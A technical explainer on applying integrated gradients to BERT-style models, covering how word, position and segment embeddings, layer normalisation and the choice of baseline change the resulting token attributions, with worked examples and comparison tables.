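# Position and segment embeddings in integrated gradients for BERT-style models

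## What does BERT add together before its first layer, and what does integrated gradients do with it?

BERT is a neural network for processing text that researchers at Google released in 2018. It turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, every vector takes in information from all the others. Users then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on labelled examples of their own task, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or whether two sentences mean the same thing.

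Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a BERT-style model by giving every part of the input a positive or negative number for its share in the output. For each word, BERT adds up three vectors (one for the word itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for the sentence, or segment, it belongs to) and rescales the result before passing it to the first layer. To explain a prediction in terms of words, one has to decide what to do with the position and segment vectors.

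### From text to vectors

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, designed the input so that one sequence can hold either a single text or a pair, such as a question and a passage that contains the answer. The notebook *section2 tf.ipynb* has a pair short enough to follow all the way: "This is the first sentence." and "This is the second one." A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into units from a fixed vocabulary, turns the pair into 15 tokens and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. Common words have entries of their own, while a rarer word comes apart, so that "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less". For bert-base-uncased, a version of BERT that ignores capital letters, the pair looks like this:

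| Position | Token | Word id | Segment id |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [CLS] | 101 | 0 |
| 1 | this | 2023 | 0 |
| 2 | is | 2003 | 0 |
| 3 | the | 1996 | 0 |
| 4 | first | 2034 | 0 |
| 5 | sentence | 6251 | 0 |
| 6 | . | 1012 | 0 |
| 7 | [SEP] | 102 | 0 |
| 8 | this | 2023 | 1 |
| 9 | is | 2003 | 1 |
| 10 | the | 1996 | 1 |
| 11 | second | 2117 | 1 |
| 12 | one | 2028 | 1 |
| 13 | . | 1012 | 1 |
| 14 | [SEP] | 102 | 1 |

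Three of these tokens, [CLS] and the two copies of [SEP], don't correspond to anything in the text. [CLS] opens every sequence, and a fine-tuned classifier computes its label from the last layer's vector at that position. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence before fine-tuning. [SEP] closes each segment. Both copies have the same word id, but the first belongs to segment 0 and the second to segment 1.

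Some special tokens do not occur in the example. [PAD] fills up short sequences so that several can go through the network together, and an attention mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry per token, keeps the other tokens from attending to it. [MASK] is used in pre-training, the first and much larger round of training, in which BERT learns to fill in missing words. Devlin and colleagues randomly chose 15% of the tokens for BERT to predict, then replaced 80% of those with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. [MASK] never appears in fine-tuning. [UNK] replaces anything outside the vocabulary.

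BERT's embedding module, which comes before the first layer, starts from three tables of learned vectors. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two models in the original paper, each vector has 768 numbers. By default, the word table has 30,522 rows, the position table 512 and the segment table 2, according to the *BERT* documentation page from Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers library, which many people use to run the model. The size of the position table limits a sequence to 512 tokens. The word table holds about 23.4 million of BERT-base's 110 million parameters, the position table 393,216 and the segment table 1,536.

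Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert* shows what happens next. The module looks up each token's word id, position and segment id in the three tables. For the example pair every lookup returns a grid of 15 × 768 numbers, and the module adds the three grids entry by entry. For the token at place *t*, with word vector *w*, position vector *p* and segment vector *g*, the raw sum is

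$$s_t = w_t + p_t + g_t .$$

In the code, the segment vectors are called token-type embeddings. The word "this" has the same word vector at positions 1 and 8, so the two raw sums differ only because of the position and segment vectors added to it. These added vectors are the only part of BERT's input that carries word order.

Layer normalisation follows. For each token separately, it subtracts the mean μ of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β to each dimension:

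$$u_t = \gamma \odot \frac{s_t - \mu(s_t)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(s_t) + \varepsilon}} + \beta ,$$

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, the normalised sum, is again a grid of 15 × 768. Because μ and σ come from the whole sum, the same word vector leaves this step with a different size in different company, and subtracting the position vector afterwards no longer gives the word's part back. The last step is dropout, which during training sets a random tenth of the numbers to zero. It is off at evaluation, and so plays no part in an explanation.

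Two behaviors of this code matter when computing attributions. First, if the caller supplies no position ids, the module numbers the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if the caller supplies no segment ids, it puts every token in segment 0. Second, the module accepts vectors in place of word ids, in which case it skips only the word lookup and still adds position and segment vectors to them.

### Integrated gradients

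IG needs a continuous path from one input to another, and token ids are discrete. The ids for "first" and "second" are 2034 and 2117, and their midpoint, 2075.5, is not in the vocabulary. Rounding it would give an unrelated token, since the numbering carries no meaning. One also cannot take a gradient with respect to an index, according to the help pages of Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch. Vectors can be both averaged and differentiated. The average of the vectors for "first" and "second" is another list of 768 numbers, which BERT's layers can process even though no word has that vector. Position and segment vectors can be averaged in the same way, even though there is no segment 0.5.

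Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method. Let *F* be the network as a function from input numbers to one output number, for instance the probability that a fine-tuned BERT gives to the label "not equivalent" for the sentence pair. Let *x* be the real input and *x′* a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. The attribution to coordinate *i* is

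$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside *F* moves along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average sensitivity of the output to coordinate *i* along that line, and the factor in front is how far that coordinate moves.

The gradient at the real input takes much less computation than averaging gradients along the line, but it can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which would make x look irrelevant, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second,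 so its average is ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over *m* steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} .$$

In the example above, 5 steps give 0.8 and 101 steps give 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% for most networks, though they used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation model.

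The error is easy to check because IG has a property that its inventors call completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x') .$$

The attributions add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the terms for all coordinates add up to the derivative of *F* with respect to α, and integrating that derivative from 0 to 1 gives the difference in output. Software can compare the sum of the computed attributions with this difference, and the gap between them is called the convergence delta. A small delta means that the integral was approximated well. It is not evidence that the baseline was sensible, because completeness holds for every baseline.

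It also holds for every smooth path between the two points, straight or curved. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is simple and symmetric. It is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two variables that play the same role in the function and equal each other in both the input and the baseline. This argument assumes the user has already decided which numbers count as the variables.

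For the sentence pair, *x* has 15 × 768 = 11,520 coordinates, and IG gives each of them an attribution. Nobody wants to read 11,520 numbers, so the usual practice, which Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret* follows in its example with film reviews, is to add up the 768 attributions of each token:

$$A_t = \sum_{d=1}^{768} \mathrm{IG}_{t,d} .$$

The 15 token scores still add up to F(x) − F(x′). But positive and negative attributions within a token cancel, so a token may score near zero even if it has large contributions of opposite sign.

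### Baselines for text

An attribution is always relative to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with ordinary blame, where holding a cause responsible means imagining, at least implicitly, what would have happened without it. They want a baseline that carries no signal of its own and for which the network's output is close to zero. For image networks they use a black image. For text they recommend the all-zero embedding vector. They reason that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so in the limit an entirely unimportant word would have a vector of length zero. They concede that no actual text produces such an input.

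That recommendation came from networks that, unlike BERT, do not add position or segment vectors to their word vectors. The paper's two text models were a convolutional network that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for and a translation system built on LSTMs, which process words one after another. In these models, "the zero embedding" could mean only a zero word vector. In BERT, it could mean a zero word vector with the position and segment vectors still in place, or zeros in place of the entire sum. The argument about short vectors concerned words, so it does not settle which of these to use. The baseline in the translation experiment kept the real embeddings of the start and end markers, which do a job somewhat like that of [CLS] and [SEP], and set the others to zero.

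Other common baselines replace each word with a special token. These have the advantage that the vectors come from BERT's own word table, but each has some oddity:

- [PAD] suggests an empty place. In normal use, however, the attention mask hides it, so a row of visible [PAD] tokens is an unusual thing to give the network.
- [MASK] stood for a missing word throughout pre-training, though only about 12% of the tokens were [MASK] at any one time. A text in which every word is [MASK] is far from anything in that training, and a fine-tuned classifier has had no [MASK] tokens in its fine-tuning data at all.
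- The unknown token [UNK] marks a word that the tokenizer could not represent, which is not quite the same as no word. It is also rare, because the tokenizer can usually break an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* also lists neutral text and average embeddings as possible baselines, and warns that the choice substantially affects the attributions.

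### Choosing where the line runs

The *x* in the formula can also be a value computed inside the network. Layer integrated gradients (LIG), as Captum's *Layer Attribution* describes it, applies IG to the inputs or outputs of a module in the network. To apply it to the output of a module such as the word table, the user runs the network once on the real input and once on the baseline, and records the module's output each time. The straight line then runs between the two recorded outputs. At each step, the user replaces the module's output with the interpolated values, lets the rest of the network compute its result, and takes the gradient with respect to those values. The attributions have the same shape as the module's output. Up to approximation error, they still add up to the difference between the two predictions, as long as the chosen module accounts for everything that differs between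 the two runs. LIG also avoids the problem with ids, because the ids stay whole numbers and only the vectors later in the network are interpolated.

In BERT, the choice of module therefore affects the explanation. A straight path through the output of the word embedding table changes the word vectors and can leave the position and segment vectors at their real values. A straight path through the raw sum changes whatever differs between input and baseline in all three vectors at once, and gives one score for the total. A straight path through the normalised sum does the same, but after layer normalisation has rescaled the values. Because that rescaling is not linear, a straight line before it is in general a curve after it. Each option correctly applies IG to some function, so completeness is not a basis for choosing among them. The remaining choices are which of the three vectors should change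 along the path and whether the path should run before or after layer normalisation.

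## What changes in the calculation when the path runs through word vectors, the raw sum or the normalised sum?

To compare paths through the word vectors, the raw sum and the normalised sum, it helps to cut the network at two points. Let *G* be everything that happens after the addition, so that *G* turns a grid of raw sums *s* into the output number. Let *N* be layer normalisation and *H* everything that comes after it. Then

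$$G(s) = H(N(s)) .$$

Word-only paths and paths through the raw sum both feed into *G*. A path through the normalised sum skips *N* and feeds into *H*.

### Word vectors and the raw sum with a matched baseline

Suppose the baseline for the sentence pair replaces its 12 ordinary tokens with [MASK] and keeps [CLS], both copies of [SEP] and all the position and segment ids. The word "second" is at position 11. Its position and segment vectors are the same in the input and the baseline, so they cancel in the difference:

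$$s_{11} - s'_{11} = (w_{11} + p_{11} + g_{11}) - (w'_{11} + p_{11} + g_{11}) = w_{11} - w'_{11} .$$

The points along the two paths coincide as well. For every α between 0 and 1,

$$s' + \alpha\,(s - s') = \big[\,w' + \alpha\,(w - w')\,\big] + p + g .$$

The left side is a point on the straight line through the raw sum. The right side is a point on the word-only path after BERT has added the fixed position and segment vectors. *G* therefore has the same input on both paths. A small change in one coordinate of a word vector changes the same coordinate of the raw sum by the same amount, so the gradients are equal too. IG multiplies an average gradient by a displacement, and both are the same on the two paths, so all 11,520 attributions are equal, not just the 15 token scores.

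The equality holds at each step of the numerical sum, so a run with only 5 steps gives the same rough approximation on both paths, with the same convergence delta. The equality also holds whatever *G* contains. *G* includes layer normalisation, which makes no difference here because both paths come before it.

The equality does not require a straight path. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that points on a straight line between two word vectors can lie far from any real word, so they bend the path to pass close to real words. Adding the same position and segment vectors to every point shifts the path without changing its shape, so the equality still holds. For the same reason, switching from word vectors to the raw sum does not address their objection.

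In Hugging Face's BERT code, the raw sum is computed by plain addition and is not the output of any module. A user who wants to attribute to it therefore has to read it as the input of the layer normalisation module, which Captum allows through an option. With a matched baseline, the user can attribute to the output of the word embedding table instead, because it gives the same numbers.

A word-only score still depends on position, even though the position vector gets no score of its own. The gradient comes from a network with the position vector in place, so the score for "second" applies to that word at position 11 of that pair.

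### When position and segment vectors move too

If the baseline has other position or segment ids, the differences no longer cancel:

$$s - s' = (w - w') + (p - p') + (g - g') .$$

Let all three lookups move together, each along its own straight line and with the same α. Their sum then moves along the straight line from *s′* to *s*. Write *D* for the average gradient of *G* along that line:

$$D = \int_0^1 \nabla G\big(s' + \alpha\,(s - s')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

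Because *G* depends on the three vectors only through their sum, its gradient with respect to each of them is its gradient with respect to the raw sum. The word, position and segment attributions are therefore (w − w′) ⊙ *D*, (p − p′) ⊙ *D* and (g − g′) ⊙ *D*, and

$$(w - w') \odot D + (p - p') \odot D + (g - g') \odot D = (s - s') \odot D .$$

The right side is the attribution to the raw sum, so the three attributions add up to it exactly in each coordinate. Captum can do this calculation in one run because it accepts a list of modules and interpolates their outputs together, provided no module in the list produces the input of another. BERT's three embedding tables meet that condition.

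The same formula limits what the three scores can show. In each coordinate, it multiplies the movements of the word, position and segment vectors by the same gradient term. If the word vector moves by 0.04 in some coordinate and the position vector by 0.01, the word gets four times as much attribution from that coordinate as the position, whatever the network does with the sum. The ratio can be different for the token scores, which add up 768 coordinates with different gradients. But the network never receives the word and position vectors separately, so IG can distinguish their contributions only by how far each vector moves.

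Running the calculation separately for each embedding table holds the other two vectors at their real values each time. The three average gradients therefore come from three different lines, and the results need not add up to the score for the raw sum.

Even when the word, position and segment scores come from a joint run, they may not add up to a score taken after layer normalisation. A Captum maintainer pointed to this step when a user reported mismatched totals, in a thread that Lightrun reposted as *Relationship between LayerIntegratedGradients & configure_interpretable_embedding_layer*.

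### How an interaction gets divided

A network with two inputs is enough to show what changes when the position vector moves. Suppose the raw sum *h* has two coordinates and the output is their product, F(h) = h₁h₂. If the word vector is (2, 0) and the position vector is (0, 3), then h = (2, 3) and the output is 6.

Hold the position fixed and start the word at zero. The path is h = (2α, 3), along which the gradient with respect to h₁ is always 3. The word moves by 2 in that coordinate and not at all in the other, so its attribution is

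$$2 \int_0^1 3\,d\alpha = 6 .$$

Now start both vectors at zero. The path is h = (2α, 3α), and the gradient is (3α, 2α). The attributions are

$$\text{word: } 2 \int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3 , \qquad \text{position: } 3 \int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3 .$$

The word's score has halved, although the function and the input are the same. In both cases the output at the baseline is 0 and completeness holds exactly, so the convergence delta cannot be used to detect the change. The word-only path gives the word the whole interaction, as would a path that first moved the position into place, without changing the output, and then moved the word. A path that moves only the position and keeps the word at (2, 0) gives the position 6. Adding the scores from these two runs would give 12, twice the actual change in the output.

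If the position also has an effect of its own, the attributions from the two paths add up to different totals. Take F(h) = h₁h₂ + h₂, which is 9 at the same input. With the position fixed, the output at the baseline is 3, and the word gets the remaining 6. With both starting at zero, the output at the baseline is 0, so the word gets 3 and the position gets 6. The totals differ because the word-only path includes the position's own contribution in the baseline output and gives it no score.

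Products like these occur in BERT's first layer. There, attention compares a query computed from one token with a key computed from another by taking their dot product. Leaving aside layer normalisation and the bias terms, the score between tokens *i* and *j* is proportional to

$$(w_i + p_i + g_i)^{\top} M\,(w_j + p_j + g_j) ,$$

where the matrix *M* combines the learned query and key weights. Multiplied out, this has nine terms. One pairs a word vector with a word vector, and four pair a word vector with a position or segment vector. The other four contain no word vector and stay constant on a word-only path. Layer normalisation subtracts each vector's mean and divides the terms by the two tokens' standard deviations, but it doesn't remove the pairings.

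No theorem determines how to divide such an interaction. Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics that switches variables from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all orders. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 3), IG attributes the entire change to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik attributes half to each variable. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. For the product above, both methods attribute 3 to each variable. Starting from zero made the arithmetic convenient, but BERT has no position that represents the absence of position, so a user who varies position along the path must also choose a baseline for it.

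### What layer normalisation does to a straight line

Everything so far happened before layer normalisation. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) splits the operation into two steps. Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the hyperplane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales the result to length √d, which is about 27.7 for BERT-base, where d = 768 (the constant ε makes it slightly shorter). The outputs of these two steps therefore lie on a sphere. The learned scale γ turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the learned shift β moves it. According to *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024), every final output therefore lies on the intersection of a hyperplane and a hyperellipsoid.

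As α goes from 0 to 1 along a straight line through the raw sum, the normalised vector moves along an arc on a sphere. Fixing the length causes the curve, since subtracting the mean keeps a straight line straight. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the same projection to keep a language model's internal vectors at a constant length. In its formulas, a step perpendicular to a vector turns it by the arctangent of the step's length relative to the vector's. A step as long as the vector turns it by 45°, and one three times as long by only about 72°, so equal steps before normalisation become unequal steps after it.

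Before γ and β are applied, normalised vectors all have the same length and lie on a sphere, so a straight line between two of them passes through the sphere's interior. If the two vectors form an angle φ, the midpoint has cos(φ/2) times their length, which is 0.87 for 60° and 0.71 for 90°. Layer normalisation never produces such a short vector from ordinary text, so the first layer never received one in training. Since an attention score multiplies two of these vectors, shrinking both to 0.71 of their length halves the score, ignoring β and the bias terms. Attention halfway along the path is then more evenly spread than it would be for vectors of normal length pointing in the same directions.

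A path through the raw sum avoids the short vectors. But the points on the arc mix the directions of the input and the baseline, so the path still includes the blends of two words that Sanyal and Ren object to.

### Why the split between tokens changes

The chain rule connects the two kinds of path. Layer normalisation treats each token separately, so the normalised vector of token *t* depends only on that token's raw sum. Adding up the token's 768 raw-sum attributions therefore gives

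$$A_t = \int_0^1 \sum_i (s_{t,i} - s'_{t,i})\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial s_{t,i}}\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \sum_j \frac{\partial H}{\partial u_{t,j}}\,\frac{d u_{t,j}}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha ,$$

where *u* is the normalised sum as it moves along its arc. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced quantities like the terms on the right. They call the amount of IG's attribution that passes through a unit inside the network its conductance, and the conductances of any one layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then proved that conductance is IG along the curve that the layer's values trace out. It can be computed by multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in the unit's value since the previous step.

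In BERT, the path through the raw sum becomes an arc after normalisation. A token's score is the same whether it is computed on the raw sum or along this arc, although the 768 numbers that add up to it differ. The path through the normalised sum is instead a straight line with the same ends as the arc. By completeness, the total over all tokens is the same for both paths.

If only one token differs between input and baseline, its score must equal the whole change in the output, so layer normalisation can't affect it. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) describes a method that always works this way, moving one word from its baseline while all the others keep their real values. Because each word's score then comes from a different baseline, the scores need not add up to a single change in the output. The arc and the straight line also give the same token scores if the output is a sum of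 separate functions, one for each token. The scores can differ only if at least two tokens move, their effects interact, and the arcs change the balance between them along the way.

### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose each token's input vector, after subtracting the mean, is at a right angle to its baseline vector, and let *r* be the length of the input vector divided by the length of the baseline vector. Let *c* be the component of the normalised vector in the direction of the input, measured so that it rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. On a straight line through the raw sum,

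$$c(\alpha) = \frac{r\alpha}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2 + r^2\alpha^2}} .$$

On a straight line through the normalised sum, c(α) = α for every token, whatever its *r*. Token 1 has r = 1, and token 2 has r = 3:

| α | Both tokens, path after normalisation | Token 1, path before normalisation | Token 2, path before normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
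| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let the output be the product F = c₁c₂, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to c₁ is c₂, so token 1's attribution is the integral of c₂ over the movement of c₁. On the path after normalisation, this is

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} ,$$

and token 2 gets the other half.

For the path before normalisation, keep r₁ = 1, write *r* for r₂ and substitute t = α/(1 − α), which runs from 0 to infinity. Then

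$$c_1 = \frac{t}{\sqrt{1+t^2}} , \qquad c_2 = \frac{rt}{\sqrt{1+r^2t^2}} , \qquad dc_1 = \frac{dt}{(1+t^2)^{3/2}} ,$$

and the attribution of token 1 is

$$A_1 = \int_0^\infty \frac{rt}{\sqrt{1+r^2t^2}\,(1+t^2)^{3/2}}\,dt .$$

A further substitution, z = √((1 + r²t²)/(1 + t²)), turns the integrand into a constant. As *t* goes from 0 to infinity, *z* goes from 1 to *r*, and

$$A_1 = \frac{r}{r^2-1}\int_1^r dz = \frac{r(r-1)}{r^2-1} = \frac{r}{r+1} .$$

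Completeness leaves 1/(r + 1) for token 2. With r = 3, token 1 gets 0.75 and token 2 gets 0.25. (At r = 1 the substitution divides by zero, but the two components are then equal throughout, and each token gets ½.)

Token 2 turns early, so c₂ is already close to 1 when token 1 makes most of its movement, and the movement of c₁ counts nearly in full. The token that turns later therefore gets more of the credit for the interaction. If both ratios can vary, the split depends only on r₂/r₁, and a quotient of 9 would give shares of 0.9 and 0.1. So if the two baseline vectors have the same length, the token with the longer input vector gets the smaller share. This fits poorly with the reasoning of Sundararajan and colleagues, who expected unimportant words to have short vectors.

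The right angle in the example exaggerates the effect. With a matched baseline, both ends of a token's path contain the same position and segment vectors, which tends to bring the ends closer together, and an arc between close vectors stays near the straight line. The example also uses a product of two numbers in place of BERT. It shows that the split can change a good deal, but not how much it changes for a typical review or sentence pair. In another thread that Lightrun reposted, a user who compared the word table with the whole embedding module reported that the scores of certain words changed "quite a bit" with some models.

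### Three different zeros

The path behaves like those above when only the word vectors have an all-zero baseline, but setting the whole raw sum to zero causes a numerical failure.

On the path from zero to *s*, the point at α is α*s*. Layer normalisation removes length, so α*s* and *s* have the same normalised vector unless α is so small that the constant ε (10⁻¹² by default in BERT) matters. If the numbers in a raw sum have a standard deviation of 0.05, the normalised vector is within a millionth of its final value by α = 0.02, the first of 50 equal steps. Nearly all the change in the output happens before the software takes its first gradient. Every token score is therefore close to zero, and the convergence delta is about as large as the change that the scores should add up to.

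The attributions for single coordinates are no better. The gradient at α*s* is 1/α times the gradient at *s*, so with 50 equal steps, each coordinate's attribution is about 4.5 times the product of its value and its gradient at the input. With 100 steps, the factor is about 5.2. The attributions cancel within each token, but their magnitudes keep growing as the user adds steps, until the steps are small enough to capture the change near zero.

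A straight path through the normalised sum can have the same endpoints and avoid this problem. The zero raw sum normalises to β, and the path from β to N(s) moves at a constant rate. Setting the normalised sum itself to zero gives a third baseline with its own output, H(0), so its attributions add up to a different total.

The table lists what each path holds fixed, where it starts and what its attributions add up to. All paths end at the real input, and s′ = w′ + p′ + g′ is the baseline's raw sum.

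| Path | Held fixed | Starting point | Attributions sum to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | Position and segment vectors, at their real values | w′ + p + g | G(s) − G(w′ + p + g) |
| Raw sum, matched baseline | Nothing, but position and segment vectors are equal at both ends | w′ + p + g | G(s) − G(w′ + p + g), with every attribution the same as for word vectors only |
| Raw sum, other position or segment ids in the baseline | Nothing | w′ + p′ + g′ | G(s) − G(s′) |
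| All three lookups together | Nothing | w′, p′ and g′ | G(s) − G(s′), once the three tables' attributions are added |
| One lookup at a time, in three runs | The other two lookups, at their real values | A different point in each run | A different change in output for each run; the three need not add up to G(s) − G(s′) |
| Normalised sum | Nothing | N(s′) | H(N(s)) − H(N(s′)), the same total as for the raw sum, but possibly split differently between tokens |

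## What does a score for a position or segment embedding mean, and what should it be compared with?

An IG user can choose a word-embedding baseline that resembles an absent word. BERT has no equivalent for position, because every token it processes, including [MASK] and [PAD], has a position embedding. A position score therefore compares a token's actual position with either another position or a vector that doesn't represent any position.

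When the token, position and segment embeddings are interpolated together, the position attribution is (p − p′) ⊙ *D*, where *D* is the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. The baseline vector p′ sets how far the position vector moves and helps determine that line. The table lists five candidates for p′. A forced zero is a score that is exactly zero because the vector is the same in the input and the baseline.

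| Position vectors in the baseline | What the position scores measure | Tokens with a forced zero |
|---|---|---|
| Real values | Nothing; only words get scores | All |
| Position 0 for every token | The effect of spreading the tokens out from position 0 to their real places | [CLS] |
| Random permutation | The effect of turning a scrambled order into the real one | Any token that the permutation leaves in place |
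| Zero vector | The effect of adding a position vector, compared with adding none | None |
| Average position vector | The effect of this place, compared with an average of places | None |

### Zero ids

The zero-id baseline sets all position and segment ids to 0. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* uses it to compute separate scores for the three embeddings. The zeros are row numbers, so they select learned vectors. In the sentence pair from the beginning, all 15 tokens get the vector of position 0.

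Giving every token the same position vector removes word order, because BERT can no longer tell which token came first. Any row of the position embedding table would do this, but using position 7 instead of position 0 would move the forced zero from [CLS] to the first [SEP] and change the other scores.

Position 0 is also an unusual choice, because BERT normally uses its vector only with [CLS]. Wennberg and Henter (2024) point out in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* that this makes the vector largely arbitrary. Adding any vector *v* to the position-0 vector and subtracting *v* from the word vector of [CLS] leaves their sum unchanged, so a fine-tuned classifier would make the same prediction on every ordinary text. In the zero-id baseline, however, the vectors for all tokens other than [CLS] would shift by *v*, and their position scores would change.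 The scores therefore depend partly on how training happened to split the sum between the two vectors.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found two extreme values in the first position vector of the released BERT-base model, one of them in dimension 557. They found no such pattern in its other position vectors, its segment vectors or its word vectors. Only [CLS] receives these two values from the position table in an ordinary input, but every token receives them in a zero-id baseline. The path therefore removes them from every token except [CLS], and part of each of those tokens' position scores reflects this removal.

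Luo and colleagues also attributed the extreme values throughout BERT's later layers to position vectors. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) disputes this because multilingual BERT also has position vectors but shows no major outliers. This disagreement about causes doesn't affect the measurement of BERT-base's first position vector.

All-zero ids are a less strange baseline for segments, because BERT sees them whenever it processes a single text. Here, the baseline marks both sentences as one segment. The eight tokens at positions 0 to 7 already belong to segment 0, so their segment scores must be zero. The segment embeddings of the other seven tokens all change by the same vector, g₁ − g₀, so their scores can differ only because of the gradients. For a single text, every segment score is zero because the input's segment ids match the baseline's.

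The baseline forces these zeros, so they are not evidence that BERT ignores the first sentence's segment label. A baseline with segment 1 everywhere would force zeros for the second sentence instead. A baseline at the midpoint of the two segment vectors would avoid forced zeros, but no text has that segment vector.

### Shuffled positions

A comment in Captum's tutorial code mentions a random permutation of the position ids as another option for the baseline. It uses each position once, so no two tokens share a position, but the scores depend on which permutation is drawn. Whatever the length of the text, a random permutation leaves one token in place on average, and there is about a 63% chance that it leaves at least one. Any such token must score zero because its position is the same in the input and the baseline. A user would want to average over several permutations and leave [CLS] at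 position 0.

Whether shuffling positions reveals anything about order depends on the words in the baseline. If the input is a single text and the baseline replaces every ordinary word with [PAD], shuffling the positions of these identical tokens produces the same collection of raw embedding sums. BERT's layers have no other source of information about order, so the classifier's output on the baseline stays the same, and so does the total attribution. Shuffling only changes how IG divides that total between words and positions.

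A baseline for measuring the effect of word order should keep the real words and shuffle only the positions. The attributions then add up to the output on the real text minus the output on the scrambled text. But whether IG attributes this difference to position or to the words depends on how the baseline is constructed. For example, if the baseline for "dog bites man" exchanges the position vectors of "dog" and "man", BERT receives the same raw embedding sums as for "man bites dog". Exchanging the words and leaving the position vectors alone produces the same sums. A classifier gives the same output for both baselines, so the attributions have the same total, but IG assigns all of it to position in the first case and to the words in the second.

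This happens because a text's order depends on which word is paired with which position. The position ids are 0, 1, 2 and so on for every text, so they differ between texts only in how many there are.

### Zero and average vectors

One objection to using a zero position vector as the baseline is that BERT was never trained on a token without a position vector. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar objection to zero word vectors in models that predict the next word, because such models never learned to treat zeros as an absence of information. Still, a zero position vector seems like a natural counterpart to the all-zero word vector that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and it doesn't cause the numerical failure described earlier as long as the word vectors keep the raw sum away from zero.

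A second problem, separate from unfamiliar inputs, is that a position's score against a zero baseline can change even when the model's predictions don't. Suppose we add the same vector *v* to every row of the position table and subtract it from every row of the word table. All raw sums and predictions stay the same, but each position vector's displacement from zero changes from *p* to *p* + *v*, which changes its score. An all-zero word baseline has the same problem, but [MASK] and [PAD] baselines avoid it because their word vectors shift by the same amount as all the others.

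BERT-base's word vectors share a large component that could be moved to the position table without changing any prediction. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) reports that the model's 29,528 usable word vectors have an average length of 1.410, with a standard deviation of 0.191. The mean of these vectors has length 0.937. This shared component also limits what comparing the sizes of word and position vectors can show. A position vector may be short because position has little effect, or because training put a shared component into the word table.

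An average position vector passes this test because it shifts by *v* along with the vectors it averages. For words, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) includes the mean of all the input embeddings of RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, among its baselines. Like the zero-id baseline, an average position vector removes order by giving every token the same vector, but it doesn't favour one position. Leaving position 0 out of the average would also remove the ambiguity between its vector and that of [CLS].

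The average still doesn't match any position BERT was trained on. Wennberg and Henter plotted the 512 position vectors of albert-base-v2, a smaller relative of BERT, along their two main directions of variation. From position 0 to 511, the vectors form almost a full circle, with the first and last off the curve. Their average therefore lies near the middle of the circle, where there are no position vectors.

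### The case for holding position fixed

Most people who ask for an explanation of a text classifier's prediction want to know which words led to it. A matched baseline answers this because each word's score measures its effect at the place where it occurs, with the position vectors serving as context. Calling a word missing also assumes that its position remains. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses [MASK] as the IG baseline for a model trained to fill in masked tokens, on the grounds that [MASK] had come to represent "no information at this position".

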